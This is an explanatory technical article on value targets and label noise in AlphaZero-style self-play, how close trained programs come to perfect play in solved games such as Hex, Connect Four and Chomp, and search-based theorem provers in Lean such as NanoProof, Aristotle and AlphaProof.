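The final result is a noisy label for a position because it depends on every move that follows, including many that have nothing to do with the position. A bootstrapped target avoids most of this noise by using the network's own estimate of a later position instead of the final result. The idea predates deep learning. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) trained a Go evaluation function this way, replacing the unknown true value of the next position with the function's current estimate.

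Schrittwieser and colleagues use a general form of this target for MuZero:

```
target = u₁ + γ·u₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·uₙ + γⁿ·ν
```

Here u₁ to uₙ are the rewards from the next n steps, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and ν is the search's estimate of the value at step n. For Atari video games, which can last 30 minutes and award points along the way, n is 10. For Go, chess and shogi, the n steps run to the end of the game. The only reward in these games is the final result and there is no discount, so the target is z.

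With n = 1, the bootstrapped target for the first position in the example with ten only-moves is the estimate after one more move. If the estimates are correct, this is 0.26 when the player finds the move and −1 when the player misses it. The target's average is again 0.20, but its variance is about one thirteenth that of the final result, so about a thirteenth as many games give the same precision.

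The saving depends on the later estimate being accurate. If the network values the next position at 0.80 instead of 0.26, the target for the first position averages 0.71, no matter how many games the program plays. Bootstrapping with n = 1 also passes information back slowly, because each update corrects a position using only the one after it, whereas the final result labels all ten positions as soon as the game ends.

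By contrast, a program can update a bootstrapped target by recomputing the estimate with its latest network, whereas the result of an old game always reflects the play of old players. A variant of MuZero called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again and uses the new move probabilities in 80% of its training updates. Its value targets extend five steps ahead and end in an estimate from a recent copy of the network. With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, it reached a median score of 731%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best earlier method with the same amount of play reached 431%. Schrittwieser and colleagues changed several settings at once, including how often they reused each position, so the gain does not measure the effect of the value target alone.

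### Search values and mixtures

The program could also use the search's estimate of the current position as the label. This estimate has much less noise than z because it averages hundreds of simulations and does not depend on how the rest of the game goes. It is biased, however, because the value network supplies most of the evaluations inside the search. The bias shrinks near the end of a game, where more simulations reach a final result.

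Silver and colleagues mention two earlier chess programs that also learned from search. KnightCap adjusted the evaluation at the end of its search's main line and reached human master level. Meep adjusted the evaluation of every position in the search tree and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Both started from features that people had designed, and Meep's evaluation was a weighted sum, so their success is weak evidence about which training target would suit AlphaZero.

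A mixed target is a weighted average of the final result and the search value. Suppose the players' true value in a position is 0.20 and the search always returns 0.60. The table gives the expected squared error of the average label for each target after different numbers of games.

| Target | 1 game | 10 games | 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| Half result, half search value | 0.28 | 0.064 | 0.042 |
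| Search value only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

After one game, the biased search value is the best label. After ten, the mixture is best, and from 18 games onwards the plain result is at least as good as either. A network pools evidence from similar positions, so common types of position behave like those with many games (the right-hand column) and rare types like those with few (the left-hand column). Using the same weight to mix search value and result in every position is therefore a compromise between common and rare types.

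The table treats the search's error as fixed, but the search value comes from the network being trained. If the search returned the network's own estimate, a network that valued the position at 0.60 and trained on search values alone would have a target of 0.60, so its estimate would never improve. With the equal mixture, the average target would be 0.40 in the first round, 0.30 in the next, and so on towards 0.20, the position's true value for these players. Even a small share of real results would keep moving the estimate towards that value.

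This arithmetic makes a reasonable case for mixtures, but neither the AlphaZero paper nor the MuZero paper tests one. Schrittwieser and colleagues also didn't train the same game with both final results and ten-step targets. They chose the target for each type of game to suit its length and the timing of its rewards, and their results don't show how much worse a different target would have performed.

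### More information from each game in KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, keeps the final result as its value target but learns more from each game. Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a whole game provides only one noisy result, a win or a loss, for value learning. His main training run produced 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, so about 57 positions shared each result.

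The simplest remedy is to play more games with shorter searches, but the policy network learns little from short searches because their visit counts stay close to its own probabilities. Wu therefore varied the search length. At first, the program ran a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of the turns and a fast search of 100 on the others, and it saved only the positions with a full search for training. At an average of 225 simulations per turn, the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as full searches throughout, but a third fewer positions for policy training. In Wu's tests, the random mixture did better than a range of fixed search lengths.

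However, the results now come from weaker play. If a full search found each of the ten only-moves with probability 0.99 and a fast one with probability 0.95, the average would be 0.96 per move, and the average label would fall from 0.81 to 0.33. Wu accepts slightly lower-quality games in exchange for more of them. He notes that the first version of AlphaGo trained a decent value network on games in which the policy network chose moves without search.

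Wu also adds more detailed targets from the end of the game. In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, after a bonus for the second player that is typically 7.5 points. The result z is the same for a defeat by half a point and a defeat by forty, so KataGo's network also predicts the final score difference and which player will own each intersection on the board. Two loss terms train the score prediction, one rewarding the exact score and the other rewarding predictions close to it.

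Wu explains the benefit with a game that a player loses by misjudging one region of the board. If the only label is the loss, the network gets no direct information about which part of the position caused it. Ownership labels show the error in that region, so the network should need fewer games to correct it. Because these labels come from the final board and not from network estimates, they add no bootstrapping bias, although they still depend on the moves these players made. Wu found that they made learning noticeably more efficient, even late in his test runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. However, they depend on how Go is scored, and a checkmate in chess can't be broken down by region in a comparable way.

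Versions of KataGo released after the 2019 paper add short-term targets, which are averages of the search's evaluations over the next several turns. These averages depend on fewer future moves than the final result does, so they are less noisy, but they include the search's errors. The network predicts them through outputs separate from its estimate of the final result, which limits the harm from biased targets. Wu's 2019 tests do not include these targets.

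### MuZero: exact results without exact rules in the search

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game during search as well as at the end of each game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses in the search: the rules give the position after each simulated move, restrict the search to legal moves, and determine when a simulated game is over and who won. MuZero replaces all three with a learned model, but the real rules still determine the position after each move actually played and who wins.

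The model has three parts. The first converts the current position into an internal state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes a state and a move and computes the next state. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any state. In training, the program takes a position from a finished game and feeds the model the five moves that followed. At each step, the program compares the predicted move probabilities with the share of visits each move received in the search during the game, and the predicted value with the final result.

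The search can no longer check whether simulated moves are legal. MuZero filters out illegal moves only in the actual position on the board, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a simulated game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. For chess, MuZero extends the network's input to the last 100 board positions so that it can predict draws correctly.

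MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs using 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero used a smaller network for each evaluation, with 16 blocks of layers to AlphaZero's 20. Its model also worked well in searches much longer than the roughly 0.1-second searches used in training. When both programs had 10 seconds per move, MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with an exact simulator.

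In AlphaZero, exact results reach the network through search simulations that reach the end of a game and through the label z. MuZero removes the first source and keeps the second, and it plays no worse. Exact rules inside the search were therefore not essential at this scale of training. The experiment does not show that a program could do without exact results, because MuZero never trained on games whose winner was decided by its own model. The two programs could also share errors that a comparison of their strength would not reveal.

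The learned model did worse in Atari. MuZero's average score rose only until the search reached about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to a less accurate model than in Go. It failed completely at some games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. MuZero averaged 0 points there, against 4,753 for a human tester. The game's scoring is exact, but when every attempt scores 0, the program cannot learn from the labels which attempts came closest to scoring.

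## How strong self-play becomes, and how far that is from perfect play

In October 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, after playing 4.9 million games against itself, had won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. After 21 days of training it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its games against professionals, and after 40 days it beat Master 89–11.

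AlphaZero followed in December 2017, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and 64 newer ones training the network. In chess it overtook Stockfish 8, a champion program, after about four hours of training. After nine hours it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. In shogi it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, after 34 hours of training, it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Chess programmers objected that the Stockfish version was a year old, had too little memory and had to spend exactly one minute on every move. DeepMind's final paper, in December 2018, reported 1,000 games against Stockfish under conditions closer to those of a computer championship, of which AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6.

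AlphaZero's lead in chess did not last. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built using the same method, beat Stockfish in a major championship final in May 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its conventional search, and Stockfish has won every such final between the two since.

Perfect play means choosing a move that secures the best achievable result in every legal position. A match compares one player with another, so neither a 100–0 score nor a superhuman rating measures how close a program is to perfect play.

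### Strength against computing power

In small games, an exact solver can provide perfect play as a reference point. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest size at which the program MoHex could play perfectly. He set perfect play at zero Elo and rated everything else against it.

On every board size, the networks started at random play, improved steadily, then levelled off. While they were improving, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. The best 9×9 networks matched MoHex after just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much computation as a 9×9 board, and a 13×13 board about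 2,400 times as much.

"Level" here means scoring about half over 128 games, with the two programs taking turns to move first. The first player can always win at Hex, so a perfect opponent wins every game it starts, and a network must win nearly all its own starts to score half. This is a demanding test of play in the positions that came up in those games, but it doesn't test play in any others.

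Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They found that playing strength grows as a power of the resources used:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + (opponent's resources / own resources)^α)
```

The exponent α determines how much an advantage in resources raises a player's expected score. The last column gives this score for a player with twice its opponent's resources.

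| Game | Resource | α | Score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 65% |
| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 65% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 59% |
| Hex (Jones's data) | Training computation | about 1.3 | 71% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why additional computation improves play so much more in Hex. They varied only the width of their networks, while Jones varied both depth and width.

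In Connect Four, the curve flattened when the networks came within 10 Elo points of an exact solver, a gap at which the better player scores about 51%. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also improved little over long stretches at the end of training, but no solver exists for full-size Go, chess or shogi, so we can't tell from the flattening alone whether they were near a ceiling. Neumann and Gros suspect that these networks were too small for the computation used to train them. If the law from the small games carried over, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same training time, but that is a long extrapolation from simple networks in small games to convolutional networks in large ones. Chess programs have kept improving since 2018, so AlphaZero's plateau in chess was probably below perfect play.

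Neumann and Gros also noticed that a network's error on positions labelled by the solver poorly predicted its playing strength. So researchers who want to know how close a program is to perfect play have to check its moves as well as its results.

### Connect Four, move by move

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and Chomp, three times in each setting. They had the trained programs play 60 games against themselves and compared every move with an exact solver's.

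In Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves matched the solver's choice. All 60 games had at least one mismatch, and the first usually came on the first or second move. Matching the solver is a stricter standard than perfect play, because the solver prefers the fastest win and the slowest loss. A move that wins two turns later than necessary counts as a mismatch even though it doesn't change the result.

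One printed game allows the two kinds of error to be separated. It lasted 39 moves and had eight mismatches. Three only changed how quickly somebody would win, and the other five changed the result under perfect play:

| Move | Player | Result under perfect play before the move | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First player wins | Second player wins |
| 10 | Second | Second player wins | Draw |
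| 11 | First | Draw | Second player wins |
| 14 | Second | Second player wins | Draw |
| 22 | Second | Draw | First player wins |

The first player gave up a forced win on the opening move but still won the game. In training, such a game would label the opening +1 for that player despite the mistake. Players won from lost positions often enough to matter. In the 60 games, the solver rated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, and that player went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%).

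### Chomp and the solver's labels

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The solver can classify every position as won or lost for the player to move. Every move from a lost position leaves the opponent in a won one, so only moves from won positions count towards the match rate.

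On square boards, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. The printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards show that the program had learned this method. Adding one column removes the symmetry, and nobody knows a similarly simple rule for the rectangular boards. The match rate was 60.9% on 9×10 and 47.4% on 10×11, and the program's first move was wrong in all 60 games on each board. On the 10×11 board, only one of the 110 squares is a winning first move.

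Kong and colleagues then added a third term to the training loss. For positions with a known best move, it penalises the network for giving probability to any other move. The search, the games and the value labels did not change.

| Game | Training | Matching moves | Games without a mismatch | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
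| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The 10×11 row is the most informative. A network of the same design could learn a flawless line of play once it had correct move labels, so its size was not the obstacle. But the first player in those games was always winning and the second always losing, and the network saw few other kinds of position. From positions reached by random moves, it missed 6 of 35 wins. The samples are small, and the 9×10 results are the reverse, with no errors from random positions but errors in 26 of the 60 full games.

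The training budgets were also small. Each Chomp run played 7,000 games and used a network of nine blocks, while AlphaZero played millions of games and used 20 blocks. Neumann and Gros came within 10 Elo points of the Connect Four solver, so near-perfect play is achievable in that game. The study shows that a program can choose sensible moves most of the time and still fail to win from a winning position, and that training on self-play labels alone didn't fix this within the budget. It doesn't show that a large system would stall at 78.5%.

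### Nim and the problem of parity

Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each side moves its own pieces. The standard example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move loses if every count is even and wins otherwise. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, so every column contains two ones and the player to move loses. If the heap of 6 had one counter fewer, the middle column would contain a single one, and the player to move would win.

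In Nim, adding or removing one counter can change which player wins, whatever the other heaps look like. Neural networks generalise by treating similar positions alike, which works badly in this game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that adjusting its settings hardly helped. They argue that even slight noise in the evaluations can stop search and training from improving each other. The difficulty may extend to other impartial games, because by the Sprague–Grundy theorem every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

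Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which wins from the starting position, and an expert, which finds the right move in any position. One proposed remedy for Nim is to give the network the last few positions as well as the current one, since the difference between them shows which heap changed. Kong and colleagues tried this in Chomp with the last three positions. The match rate fell to 48.3% on the 9×10 board and stayed about the same on the 10×11 board, probably because a move in Chomp removes a whole region rather than changing a single heap.

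### Endgame tables and composed problems

Chess is too large to solve completely, but endings with few pieces can be solved. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes tablebases, which list the result under best play for every position with at most a given number of pieces. Plaat notes that they are usually built by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. He adds that the correct line in such endings can look artificial and counterintuitive. Checkers programmers also used retrograde analysis as part of solving the whole game.

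Like retrograde analysis, self-play learns from the end of the game backwards, but it covers only the endings that its own games reach. Retrograde analysis covers every ending, including those that no sensible player would allow. A tablebase can therefore test a chess program in positions it rarely practiced in training, and any disagreement about the result is the program's error. Conventional search programs make such errors too. In a 2019 cup final, Stockfish lost to Leela Chess Zero after misplaying a seven-piece ending that the tablebase lists as a draw.

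Composed puzzles give a similar test in positions with more pieces, because the composer chooses positions in which only an unlikely move wins. In one puzzle described in *Chess AI (2021)*, Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the forced checkmate. Its network gave the winning knight check a prior of 7.4% and a tempting capture 15.8%, but the search spent 7.4% of its effort on the check and 92.5% on the capture. The capture had about twice the check's prior but received about twelve times the search effort, so the low evaluation of the lines after the check must have contributed.

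In Go, exact solvers can handle local problems that ask whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such a solver on 106 problems from a well-known book, and it solved 83 within five minutes each. The solver used an AlphaZero-style network to choose which moves to try first. The network misjudged rare patterns, including one in which a player sacrifices several stones to capture the stones that took them. In one problem of this kind, it ranked a slower winning move above a faster one, and one version of the solver ran about 300,000 simulations on it before proving the faster win.

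The solver also found two answers that differ from the book's. In one problem, the solver's move saves the stones, but the book rejects it because it keeps less territory. The solver's answer was exact, but only about survival. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solver proved that a second one also works.

### Why exact results leave errors in place

Self-play labels only the positions that its games reach, so the training data has no labels to correct the network's errors on other positions. If the network undervalues a winning move, the program rarely plays it and so gets few results that would raise the estimate.

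An overvalued move can also keep its rating even if the program plays it often. Suppose the network values a losing move at +0.5. Losing games after playing the move would lower this estimate, but the opponent is a copy of the same network. If the refutation begins with a move that the network undervalues, the opponent misses it too, and the exact result of the game reinforces the mistake. Root noise and random opening moves sometimes break this pattern, but only if they lead to the right position and the players then follow up correctly.

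In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked board positions by how often they occurred in self-play games of Connect Four and Pentago, and found that a position's frequency was roughly proportional to one over its rank. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies in text. If a million different positions followed it exactly, the thousand most common would account for about half of all occurrences.

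In Connect Four, the error in the networks' values, measured against an exact solver, grew as positions became rarer. This happened even though rare positions tend to come late in the game and are easier to solve, with the solver's time falling exponentially with frequency rank. The networks were more accurate on hard positions they had seen often than on easy ones they had seen rarely. Larger networks were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

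In checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing seeds in pits, networks beyond a certain size played worse. Many games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are among the most common. The larger networks became more accurate on those positions but less accurate on early ones, where the game is usually decided. The Oware networks were still short of perfect play, since networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

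Neumann and Gros cite a chess experiment that supports the same explanation but did not use self-play. A network trained on annotated human games solved puzzles better when training sampled all positions equally than when it sampled them in proportion to how often people had played them.

### Starting from the middle of the game

If the problem is which positions get labels, one remedy is to start games from other positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* proposes Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions and starts each training game from one chosen uniformly at random. The game then continues as in AlphaZero. A game that starts late also ends sooner, so the same computation yields more final results. Because the starting position already provides variety, the designers expected to need less randomness in the moves, which brings the results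 closer to what good play would achieve.

One version of the archive stores positions from earlier training games, and the other stores positions that the search examined while choosing a move, whether or not they were played. The second covers a wider range of positions because it includes replies that the program considered and rejected, and a full game from such a position can show that the rejection was wrong. Neither version can store a position that the program's play and search have both missed. Kong and colleagues did not include Go-Exploit in their comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gap to perfect play better starting positions could close without a solver.

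## Searching for proofs with a proof assistant as judge

Some self-play labels are wrong because the opponent missed a refutation, which made a losing move look good. Theorem proving has no opponent, and once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, every goal along the way is certain to be provable, however weak the network that proposed the tactics. Labels from searches that end without a proof are less reliable, because a proof may still exist.

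### One small theorem as a tree

The following theorem states that if *p* is true and *p* implies *q*, then "*p* and *q*" or *r* is true, whatever *r* is:

```lean
theorem small (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) :
    (p ∧ q) ∨ r := by
  left
  constructor
  · exact hp
  · apply hpq
    exact hp
```

The tactics `left` and `right` choose which side of an "or" to prove, and `constructor` splits "*p* and *q*" into two goals. A search that has tried both sides has built this tree:

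```
goal: (p ∧ q) ∨ r
  left            → goal: p ∧ q
    constructor     → goals: p  AND  q
      on p: exact hp    → closed
      on q: apply hpq   → goal: p
              exact hp    → closed
  right           → goal: r
    (no tactic works)
```

Each goal needs only one tactic that works, so `left` can lead to a proof even if `right` leaves a goal that has none. But a tactic works only if every goal it leaves has a proof, so proving *p* without *q* is not enough. Researchers call this structure an AND-OR tree. *Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on its prover of the same name, compares it to a two-player game. The prover picks a tactic, and an imaginary opponent replies with the goal that is hardest to prove.

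### Values in a proof tree

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe a small open-source prover whose search closely follows that of AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. A finished proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the tree, the number of tactics on its longest branch. The value network predicts the reward still to come from a goal, which is minus the number of steps remaining. Once branches are finished, the program can calculate values from the bottom up:

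```
value of a tactic = −1 + lowest value among the goals it leaves
                    (−1 if it leaves none)
value of a goal   = highest value among its tactics
```

In the small theorem, `exact hp` closes *p*, so *p* has a value of −1. The goal *q* has a value of −2, because `apply hpq` leaves *p* to prove. The goal that `constructor` splits into *p* and *q* has the lower of their values minus one, which is −3. The `left` step subtracts one more, so the whole theorem has a value of −4. If the search later finds that `exact hpq hp` closes *q* in one step, the value of *q* rises to −1 and that of the theorem to −3. For unfinished branches, the search uses the network's estimate, as AlphaZero does.

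Only the longest branch counts toward depth, so a proof that immediately splits into two branches of ten tactics has a depth of 11, while one that takes the same twenty steps in a row has a depth of 20. Kripner and Straka say that this encourages short proofs that branch as much as possible.

The value could instead be the chance that the search will prove the goal. If the program treats the goals that a tactic leaves as independent, it multiplies their chances, so three goals with a 90% chance each give the tactic a 73% chance. A step count doesn't reflect this risk, since three goals of equal depth get the same value as one. But step counts are easier to get, because the program can read them off any proof it has found, while estimating a chance of success requires examples of both success and failure.

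### Choosing goals and tactics

When a tactic leaves several goals, the search must choose which to work on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof prioritizes the goal with the worst value. *Aristotle* describes a similar rule. Suppose one goal has a 90% chance of being proved after 100 simulations, another has a 20% chance, and the search abandons the tactic if either fails. Starting with the easy goal takes 190 simulations on average, because the search goes on to the hard one 90% of the time. Starting with the hard goal takes 120.

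Some goals cannot be proved separately. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover can apply the rule that if 2 ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ 5, then 2 ≤ 5. This leaves two goals that share an undecided number *m*. If the search works on them separately, it may prove the first with *m* = 7 and make the second impossible to prove. NanoProof and Aristotle therefore keep such goals together in one node.

Since the possible tactics are unlimited, the search can try only a sample of them. NanoProof samples six tactics for each new goal, runs them in Lean at once and discards those that cause errors. If the search keeps returning to the goal, it samples more. In a typical run, 32% of goals ended up with fewer choices because the network had repeated a tactic. Forcing variety in the first word or symbol of the tactic raised the score on validation problems by 2 percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations.

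The AlphaZero rule also needs a prior for each tactic. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, so the probability of a proof step is often split among several ways of writing it. Aristotle therefore merges tactics that have the same effect and uses each merged group's share of the samples as its prior.

### Certain successes and uncertain failures

A proof found by search may be much longer than the shortest proof. NanoProof once proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) with 30 tactics, most of which rearranged terms needlessly. Its clean-up routine, which removes one tactic at a time and checks whether the rest still proves the theorem, reduced this proof to three tactics. Without the routine, training would have labelled the theorem as 30 steps from completion. In one representative run, the routine shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, so the length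 of a valid proof straight from the search is often a poor label.

When a search fails, the goal may be false or just too hard, or an earlier tactic may have caused the failure. In the small theorem, for example, choosing `right` is a legal step, but no later tactic can then complete the proof.

NanoProof stores only successful proofs, so its value network never trains on unprovable goals and learns to predict how many steps remain assuming a proof exists. Suppose tactic A always leads to goals with eight-step proofs, while tactic B leads to goals that have five-step proofs 30% of the time and no proof otherwise. If the network cannot distinguish B's provable goals from its unprovable ones, it values them all at −5 and ranks B above A. The search can discover this error only by running simulations on B.

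Aristotle's value network also trains on failures. As a safeguard, the search can try to prove the negation of a goal as well as the goal itself. In the small theorem, applying `right` leaves the goal of showing that *r* follows from the two assumptions for every *p*, *q* and *r*. A prover can show that this is false by choosing true statements for *p* and *q* and a false one for *r*, so the goal's negative label is certain to be correct.

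If Aristotle has found no proof of a goal or its negation, it counts the goal as a failure only after significant effort. Suppose a short search leaves 100 goals unproved, 40 of which are provable. Labelling them all as failures would make 40% of the labels wrong. If a longer search proves 30 of the 40, then 10 of the remaining 70 labels are wrong, or about 14%. The extra search reduces the errors but cannot rule them out, because failing to find a proof does not disprove a goal.

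### From HyperTree Proof Search to AlphaProof

Kripner and Straka trace this kind of search back to Holophrasm, a 2016 system that combined an AND-OR tree with neural networks in Metamath, another formal language. HyperTree Proof Search, which a team at Meta published in 2022, brought the method to Lean with a much larger language model. It split proof states into separate goals so that it could divide its effort among them and reuse a goal that appeared on more than one path. Training took the equivalent of 1,260 days on a single A100, a graphics processor for neural networks, while a successor, ABEL, needed 96 days.

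DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent modelled on AlphaZero that learns from millions of problems. Its proof network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with one part that reads the proof state and another that writes the tactic. The network has three billion parameters, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper.

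According to *AlphaProof Paper*, one reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the network first trained on mathematics and computer code instead of general web text, and then on about 200,000 proofs from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. Without this preparation, few of its tactics would be valid, so the search would have few usable steps to explore.

The main loop then ran as follows:

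1. The program picks a statement from its problem set of 80 million, a figure that Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. A language model had translated them into Lean.
2. The search looks for a proof or a disproof. Either one is a checked success, so a false statement can also provide training data.
3. The network trains on the proofs found, and the improved network guides the next searches.

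NanoProof picks a statement less often once the prover has proved it, or failed to prove it, several times in a row. AlphaProof started with short searches and lengthened them over time to limit early computation on statements it had no chance of proving.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* notes that the visit counts at the root give an improved policy, as they do in board games. A completed proof is an even stronger label, because its tactics are certain to work together. NanoProof trains its policy only on these tactics. Unlike a Go program, which commits to a move before searching again, it runs one search per theorem, so an early mistake need not ruin the attempt.

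DeepMind reported AlphaProof's computation in TPU-days (one TPU-day is one chip running for a day), and Kripner and Straka list the figures. The main training loop took 80,000 TPU-days, and translating problems took another 100,000. While trying to solve each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it, which took up to 500 TPU-days per problem.

### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, for the world's best school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics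 problems. Their combined 28 points were one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

People translated the problems into Lean for the systems, which took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Some problems also ask for an answer before a proof, for example "find all functions such that ...", but a prover needs a definite statement to work on. The general-purpose language model Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore generated hundreds of candidate answers per problem, and the correct one was among them for every such problem, according to a passage of the paper that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a Lean forum thread opened by AlphaProof co-author Eric Wieser. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. Gemini's guesses could be unreliable because a wrong answer would not get past the proof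 checker.

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the four solutions and gave each full marks. The result is good evidence that search with exact labels can match strong contestants in algebra and number theory. It is weaker evidence of how widely the method applies, because it rests on three problems, each of which took a very large amount of computation.

### Writing the whole proof at once

Another family of provers, including DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, writes a complete proof before sending it to Lean. In the small theorem, such a model has to write `exact hp` without feedback from Lean showing that `constructor` has left *p* as the first goal, so it must predict what Lean will do as well as choose the steps. However, developers can use a large language model with almost no adaptation, and the model can write pages of ordinary reasoning before starting the formal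 proof.

These models typically learn from Lean's verdicts through a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of proofs for one statement, and each proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training signal for a proof is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes proofs with a positive signal more likely and the others less likely.

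If every proof in the group fails, all the signals are zero and the model learns nothing. When a model proves a statement in one attempt out of a hundred, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 8% of the time. Like REINFORCE, the method without search that expert iteration beat in Hex, GRPO credits every step of an attempt with the final result.

Whether Lean accepts a proof can also depend on the time limit for checking it. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), a prover did worst when training stopped each check after five seconds, because even fairly simple proofs needed longer and counted as failures. Limits of 10 to 30 seconds worked much better, and 15 seconds gave the best balance. Kim and Yun think a moderate limit helps by favouring short proofs, which are also less error-prone.

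One comparison of published results includes DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 both writing whole proofs and using tree search. On the test problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised olympiad and undergraduate problems, it proved 48.8% when it wrote 64 whole proofs for each problem and 55.0% with a tree search of 3,200 expansions. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the figures were 17.4% and 21.5%. Search proved more problems on both sets, but an expansion and a whole proof are different units, so the figures don't show which method makes better use of the same computing time.

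### Credit for each tactic

When Lean rejects a proof, it also marks the tactics that caused errors. Kim and Yun used these marks to add a score for each tactic to the GRPO signal. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each score and adds the result to the signal for the tactic's first token (a word or part of a word). That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `apply`, which largely determines what follows.

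If two of eight proofs succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and the ordinary GRPO signal is about 1.73 for the accepted proofs and −0.58 for the others. Adding the tactic scores gives 2.48 at the start of each tactic in an accepted proof. In a rejected proof, it gives −0.88 for tactics before the error and −0.93 from the error onwards, so the signal for sound and faulty steps differs by only 0.05. The tactic scores mainly add weight to the choice of tactic, in accepted and rejected proofs alike.

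Kim and Yun tested the method on STP-Lean, an existing prover with seven billion parameters. The table gives the share of problems it proved in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Further training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Verdict only | about 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Verdict and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |

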